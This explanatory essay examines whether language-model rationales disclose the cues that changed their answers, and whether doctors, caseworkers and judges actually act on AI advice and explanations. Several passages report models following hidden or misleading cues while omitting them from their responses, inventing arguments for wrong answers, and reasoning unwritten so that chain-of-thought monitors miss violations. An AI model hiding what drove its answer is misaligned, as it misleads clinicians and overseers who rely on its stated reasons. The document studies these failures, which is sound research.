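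Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 models with publicly available weights. He gave each model 498 questions on academic subjects, first without a cue and then with each of six cues. A text cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably have higher rates. Models disclosed 79.4% of the cues presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

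These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. Young found an overall rate of 69.7% when another language model judged whether each rationale relied on the cue. On the same cases, a procedure that began by searching for telltale phrases gave 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two figures were 68.3% and 98.9%. A rationale that mentions the professor in passing and then presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning would satisfy a search for the word "professor" but perhaps not a stricter judge. DeepSeek-R1's rate in Young's study was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a looser standard for what counts as disclosure and possible updates to the model.

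Many influences can also stay hidden when the disclosure rate is high, because that rate doesn't measure how often cues change answers. Cues changed 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers on average and 22.4% of Seed-1.6-Flash's. The models' disclosure rates were 68.3% and 39.7%, respectively. Multiplying the share of answers changed by the share not disclosed gives roughly 14 hidden influences per 100 questions for each model. An auditor therefore needs to know both how often cues change a model's answers and how often the model discloses their influence.

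The largest gap Young found was between the trace and the response. By a rough count of keywords, about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the cue, compared with 28.6% of responses. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it, but the figures do not establish suppression, because a response is usually a short summary and can leave out the cue along with other details. In either case, a person who sees only the response is not told about the cue.

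### Misleading information in medical questions

A mistaken diagnosis in a hospital record can work like one of these cues. Doctors sometimes copy it from one progress note to the next until it reads like established history, and a language model that summarises the record may rely on it. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, studied this influence with 8,627 medical questions. They added either fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct to each question.

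The bare assertion misled the models more often than the fabricated evidence did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 49% of cases after the assertion and 21% after the fabricated evidence. R1-14B and GPT-OSS-120B were more susceptible to both but showed the same pattern. Attributing the assertion to a medical authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while attributing it to the patient raised the rate by only 4.

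Linzmayer and Elhadad then used 1,153 of the questions to check how often the cue appeared in the models' reasons. They counted all answers, including those the cue had not changed, so their percentages are not disclosure rates in the sense above. The cue appeared in 81% to 98% of the traces they could read, but in 7% to 90% of responses. OpenAI does not provide GPT-5.4's full trace, so for that model they had only the response.

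GPT-5.4 often followed the assertion without mentioning it, but rarely did so with the fabricated evidence. Its response left out the assertion in 87% of cases, and 61% of those responses gave the wrong answer that the assertion recommended. That is about 530 such responses per 1,000 questions (0.87 × 0.61 = 0.53). The response left out the fabricated evidence in 52% of cases, but only 2% of those responses gave the wrong answer, or about 10 per 1,000.

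*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that hints towards wrong answers to medical questions changed ChatGPT's answers in 72% of cases, Claude's in 77% and Gemini's in 82%. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half the cases with a wrong hint, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

The studies used exam questions with one correct option, and the cues were given in a single added sentence. Real records contain more conflicting information, and nobody knows which line should not affect the answer. The studies show that a sensible medical rationale can leave out what changed the answer, but not how often this happens on a ward.

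### Leaving something out and saying something false

A low disclosure rate may make written reasons look less faithful than they are. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a rationale that omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's output depends on an enormous number of calculations, and no short text could mention everything that affected it.

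They repeated the cue experiment on three small models and found that at least 80% of rationales failed to mention the cue. They then ran two other tests on the rationales that had failed. One replaced the whole rationale with three dots, and if the answer changed, the text had mattered to it. The other retrained the model to forget a single step of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of the rationales that had failed the cue test passed one of the other two.

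The tests measure different things. If replacing the text changes the answer, the text influences the answer, but it may still give the wrong impression of what mattered. For example, a rationale might lead from a patient's symptoms to the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

To test how this happens, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which R1-14B had adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace off at various points, pasted the beginning under the same question without the cue, and had the model finish the answer 30 times from each point. The cue could then influence the answer only through the pasted text, and it did so both when it was fabricated evidence and when it was a bare assertion. With fabricated evidence, the chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace. With a bare assertion, it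 did so about 70% of the way through, though models may commit to any answer late, and the study did not compare these traces with ordinary ones.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many rationales for each question, reasoning that if the accounts were incomplete, some would mention the missing cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model, gemma-3-4b-it, mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. If each rationale independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would still be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. At that rate, a doctor who read one rationale, as doctors normally do, would usually see no mention of the professor. For cues hidden in formatting or in data about the question, extra attempts made little difference.

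Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not prove a rationale false, and they do not claim that all rationales are faithful. But an incomplete rationale may be enough for a scientist studying how a model reasons and still fail a patient if it omits a mistaken diagnosis copied from an old note. To find out whether the diagnosis affected the advice, a hospital would do better to remove it from the record and rerun the model than to look for it in the rationale.

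### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Written reasons are most informative when a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, because the steps then have to contain much of the reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied how well OpenAI's models reason without writing anything down. Models did this better when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some design changes also helped. Later stages of training could make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

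Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are imperfect stand-ins for how easily someone can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. They conclude that monitoring will get harder as models become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be better at unwritten reasoning. Neither finding means that any particular rationale is false, but a model that does not need its rationale can produce the same answer with a different one.

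For now, reading a model's reasoning often helps to detect problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than looking at the model's actions and outputs alone. In the medical study by Linzmayer and Elhadad, another language model caught 78% of misled answers, with 5% false alarms, when it read an open model's trace and had guidance on what to look for. When it read responses instead, it caught at most 32% for any model.

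A monitor can also miss more violations when it is given a model's reasoning. Exame describes a British government test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated setting. The monitor missed 19% of them when it was given only the record of actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of cases or explained the result, so it is unclear how general the effect is. The reasoning may have made the violations seem justified.

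### False accounts and bad reasons

Suppose a language model advises a hospital to admit a man with chest pain. Its rationale cites changes on his heart tracing that suggest a heart attack, and the changes are real. But the model would have given the same advice without them, because a line in his file reads "consultant recommends admission". The rationale misstates why the model gave its advice, but the evidential link is sound, since the tracing justifies admission. The doctor's problem is opacity, because she does not know which part of the input produced the advice. She also wrongly believes that the tracing did, which may be worse than knowing that she does not know. If the same line appears in the file of a man who does not need admission, the model may recommend admitting him too and give some other plausible reason.

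Suppose a model advises sending a woman home because a scan last week was normal, and its explanation accurately gives this as the reason. The scan belonged to another patient with the same name, so it has no evidential link to the decision about her. The doctor knows what produced the advice, so opacity is not the problem, at least on this point. A more faithful explanation would still cite the wrong patient's scan.

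A rationale can both misstate why a model gave its answer and offer bad reasons for that answer, as when Anthropic's models took wrong answers from a cue and invented arguments for them. The disclosure rate measures only whether the rationale is true of the model. A model that always wrote "I chose C because the professor did" would score 100% even if the professor were always wrong.

To test the model in the man's case, the hospital could delete the consultant's line, leave the heart tracing in place and see whether the advice changes, then do the reverse. In the woman's case, someone needs to check whose scan it was. Her rationale makes that easier because it names the scan. A faithful explanation has this advantage even when the reason it gives is bad.

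## Whether people decide on the support they are shown

An explanation that refers to the wrong patient's scan prevents a mistake only if the doctor reads it, spots the problem and changes her mind. There must therefore also be a causal link between the support and the doctor's decision. The test is whether she would have decided differently if the score or the rationale had been different.

### How support can fail to matter

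Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, even when other information contradicts it. Suppose a doctor sees "low risk" and sends a patient home without weighing the score against the patient's laboured breathing. The output caused her decision, but any reasons printed beneath it made no difference, because she would have followed it without them. Following the output may be her best policy if the system is good and she cannot spot its errors, but then she should not write in the file that she considered the reasons.

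*Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021) contrasts automation bias in public organisations with selective adherence, in which people adopt advice only when it fits what they already believe. A parole officer who thinks a prisoner is dangerous might cite a high risk score as proof but dismiss a low one because it ignores the prisoner's attitude. The score makes the officer more confident but never changes a decision. Someone who read only the officer's files would see that the scores and decisions closely agree, and might conclude that the scores guide the decisions.

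People can also write the justification after the decision, like the doctor who admitted a woman of 84 under the ward's age rule and then copied a risk score into the notes. People who do this aren't necessarily dishonest, as the experiment with swapped photographs showed.

Each of these doctors and officers could leave the same note, such as "low risk score, discharged". To find out what influenced their decisions, researchers have to change what people see and check whether those decisions change.

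### Experiments that separate advice from reasons

The simplest study design records a doctor's decision before and after the advice. Without the first decision, a researcher cannot tell a doctor who followed the system from one who had already reached the same decision.

A study also has to include some wrong advice, because otherwise people who accept all the advice score as well as people who judge it carefully. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but it tested only cases in which the advice was correct.

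Finally, researchers can keep the advice the same and vary the explanation. In a hypothetical experiment at four hospitals, doctors read about the same patient and decide to send him home. They then see one of four things, chosen at random, and decide again. The relevant reason for admission is low blood oxygen, and the irrelevant one is a scar on his knee. The table shows how many doctors in every 100 switch to "admit".

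| What the doctors see | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a request to decide again | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| "Admit", with no reason | 60 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| "Admit", with the relevant reason | 60 | 70 | 70 | 6 |
| "Admit", with the irrelevant reason | 60 | 70 | 20 | 6 |

Doctors at Hospital A rely on the advice, which makes 55 more of them switch whether or not it comes with a reason. At Hospital B, adding a reason makes another 50 switch, but the scar works as well as the blood oxygen, so these doctors respond to the presence of a reason and not to its content. Only the doctors at Hospital C respond to the content. Almost nothing changes the minds of doctors at Hospital D. The top row matters because a few people change their minds just from taking a second look, and a researcher who left it out would attribute those changes to the advice.

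If the patient needs admission, Hospital A performs well. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a patient who can safely go home to find that 60 in 100 doctors there also follow bad advice.

Hospital D is harder to interpret, since its doctors may be careful or may accept only advice that agrees with them. The researchers could test this by advising them to send the patient home, with the scar as the reason. Doctors who objected to the scar when it favoured admission, but accept it when it favours discharge, are being selective. The researchers could also ask for written reasons, but many doctors at Hospital A would probably cite low blood oxygen after reading about it, even though mentioning it made no difference to how many switched.

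In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) vary how closely explanations match each participant's own criteria for deciding. They warn that tailoring explanations in this way can steer people, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible.

### Moles and rashes

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) combined several of these designs. In the study, 623 members of the public judged from photographs whether each of 12 moles was melanoma or harmless, once with advice from a neural network and once without. The advice was right for ten moles and wrong for two.

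Everyone who received advice saw the network's prediction and its confidence level. Some were also randomly assigned to see a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can interpret images. GPT-4V wrote a justification for whatever the other network had already predicted, so the reasons it gave played no part in the prediction.

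With advice, the public's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of explanation.

| What accompanied the prediction | Advice right | Advice wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

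Written explanations made people follow the network more, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, people given written explanations lost more accuracy than people shown only the prediction. This difference was statistically significant, although the overall differences between the four kinds of support were not. If people had used the explanations to check the advice, they would have lost less accuracy than people without them. Written explanations also made people's confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy when the advice was wrong.

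GPT-4V rarely invented features. In one case, the network misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V correctly described the mole as asymmetrical. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a person with no medical training could not know how much it should count in this case.

The overall gain depended on how often the network was right. Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the advice was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate network, written explanations would stop helping overall once it was right less than about 58% of the time (6.5/(4.8 + 6.5)).

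The study also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, in which they saw photographs of many different skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and advice raised this by about 21 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7), but that difference could be due to chance. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures for the published version.

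Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical training protects people from a system's errors. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's text against it, while a lay person uses the text to form an opinion.

That is plausible, but the result is weaker than it looks, because people who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the network would have followed bad advice without changing the measured accuracy.

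A similar problem affects the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they got nothing right when the advice was wrong. But a physician with an 11.5% chance of getting each such image right would miss two of them 78% of the time (0.885² = 0.78) even without advice. The measure therefore partly reflects how hard people found the task. This may help explain why deferential participants did worse without help, and why there were more of them among 320 medical students who took the same test.

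The written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, who became more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. This could help them decide when to refer a patient to a specialist. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* points to another effect on doctors, who may have to talk patients out of a wrong diagnosis that an AI system has explained convincingly.

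### When the reasons are visibly bad

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues had already tested whether clinicians would use an explanation to catch a faulty model. According to The Hospitalist, hospital clinicians in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

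pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises the results. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not repair the damage. Yet the explanations openly showed what was wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

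This weakens the case for openness that the pneumonia project supports. The Pittsburgh group rejected the asthma rule because it was looking for faults and had time to discuss them. The clinicians in Jabbour's study knew enough medicine to see that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia, but most of the fall in accuracy happened anyway. Their results need not conflict with those of the physicians in the skin study, since accuracy can fall by 11.3 points only among people who would otherwise have got a good many cases right.

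Radiologists in a later experiment also paid little attention to whether an explanation was correct. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, while others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

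Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 points above those who worked alone and 7.2 above those who saw a short output, which gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The reasoning did not make radiologists any better than the short output did at rejecting wrong diagnoses, although Spitzer and colleagues think it helped them identify GPT-4's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, 30.4% of answers matched GPT-4's with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the short output. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses did much worse, with 80% of answers matching GPT-4's first choice when it was wrong. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it was not.

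Part of the advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. Spitzer and colleagues found that the benefit remained after they adjusted statistically for this difference. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, though they note that this also removed the cases where help mattered most. They also did not record the radiologists' answers before they saw the advice, so a radiologist who agreed with GPT-4 may already have known the diagnosis.

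### Caseworkers and judges

Doctors in experiments may behave differently from people making real decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. In these meetings, teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and chose which to investigate. For a random subset of the reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal from home within two years. Teams were supposed to reach a view before looking at the score, so the transcripts show their decisions before and after they saw it.

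When a score matched their own judgment, caseworkers noted the match and moved on. They found mid-range scores useless. When a score differed from their judgment, they explained why it must be wrong, for example because it gave too much weight to old allegations or to a parent's drinking. "For the most part it doesn't change what I think," one said. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions.

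Many of the objections were sound. The score used none of the information in the current report, so a badly injured child with no history could score 1. But scores that matched the team's judgment left out the same information, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone criticise such a score. The caseworkers were therefore accepting scores selectively, even though each objection may have been reasonable on its own. The study covers one county shortly after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

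One of the two changed decisions shows how a true justification can leave out a cause of the decision. The team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker argued that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. The team could honestly give the cuts as its reason for investigating, but they had not been enough to prompt an investigation before the score appeared.

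In Kentucky's courts, a recommendation changed judges' decisions without giving them any new evidence. Judges could already see a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, but did not change how risk was calculated. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation, before and after the change. Decisions not to demand money rose by about 50%.

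The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases, and attributes a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation alone. Albright also checked the cases of people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a prediction to see that these people are low risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

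Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this explanation better than the idea that judges learned something new about risk, though judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted. Either way, a judge who wrote "low risk" in the file would have given a true and relevant reason, but judges had often known this before without making the same decision.

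Judges may also follow recommendations more readily for some defendants than for others. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, where software recommended alternatives to jail for low-risk offenders. Judges who used it imposed markedly less jail time but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. If judges followed the software's advice selectively, that could explain the pattern, but so could other differences in how they treat offenders.

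### When explanations and scores help

Adding explanations to advice sometimes improves decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a test with 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless moles they cleared) rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with predictions and explanations. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

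The dermatologists were experts at the exact task and could look at the mole to check what an explanation pointed to. Expertise and the ability to check are probably necessary for explanations to help people catch errors, but they are not sufficient. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

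People also need a motive to read explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with help from an AI system that predicted which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised women or borrowers who were not White, participants were more likely to overrule it, even though its recommendation would have made the most profit. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these seemed purely financial, which suggests that they preferred not to know about the discrimination. If a bank gave its staff faithful explanations, those with the most to gain from ignoring them might therefore never read them.

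A score without an explanation can also improve decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements, little changed for the others, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The score clearly influenced supervisors there, unlike the caseworkers in Douglas County. This may be because the caseworkers saw the score only after making up their minds, but the two counties also differed in the people involved and the decisions they made.

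Researchers disagree about when to show clinicians the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so that it does not anchor their thinking. In their study, showing the advice first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 points among those who saw written explanations. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones made little difference. Both could be right, because a doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may resist good advice as firmly as bad. In the skin study, the two orders produced about the same final accuracy. Deciding first makes most sense where the system's errors are serious and the doctor has a reasonable chance of catching them. It also leaves evidence of what the doctor thought before the system influenced her.

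### What a record of human review proves

Many institutions record that a person reviewed an automated recommendation, whether by a signature, a ticked box or a sentence of explanation. The record shows that someone with authority accepted the decision, and a patient or prisoner can use it to find out whom to question. Where the system's part in the decision matters legally, the record may also be the first thing a court looks at.

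An institution can gain most of the public trust that comes with human review while doing very little reviewing. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to assess decisions about bail, sentencing and arbitration. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than decisions by a human judge. Giving a human the final say over the algorithm's recommendation removed that difference overall, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation, though the effect varied between groups of participants.

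How often reviewers disagree with the system is a poor test of how carefully they review, though auditors sometimes use it. Suppose a system is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases. A conscientious reviewer who decides independently and is also right 90% of the time will agree with it in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A lazy reviewer who reads nothing and overrules 18% of recommendations at random will also agree in 82%. The first reviewer's final decisions are right 90% of the time and the second's about 76%, but the auditor cannot see this difference unless the right answers eventually become known, and in hiring, for example, they often do not.

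Written reasons are of limited help in checking whether people decide on the support they are shown. The Colorado caseworkers could truthfully have cited the child's cuts, and the Kentucky judges could truthfully have cited the defendant's low risk. An auditor can check whether such reasons are true and relevant, which helps assess the evidential link. Checking the causal link requires some record of what the person would have done without the support, and a note written at the end cannot provide that.

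A timed record of the first decision is more useful. Suppose the ward's computer shows that the doctor entered "admit" for the 84-year-old woman at 10:02, opened the risk score at 10:05 and copied it into the file at 10:06. Unless the doctor had already seen the score elsewhere, it did not lead her to admit the woman, whatever her note suggests. It is harder to prove that a score did change a decision. If the doctor had entered "send home" at 10:02 and changed it to "admit" at 10:06, the score might have changed her mind, but so might a second look at the patient. The hospital could find out how often scores change decisions on that ward by giving its doctors old cases with altered scores. That would show how they tend to decide, but not why this doctor changed her mind about this patient.
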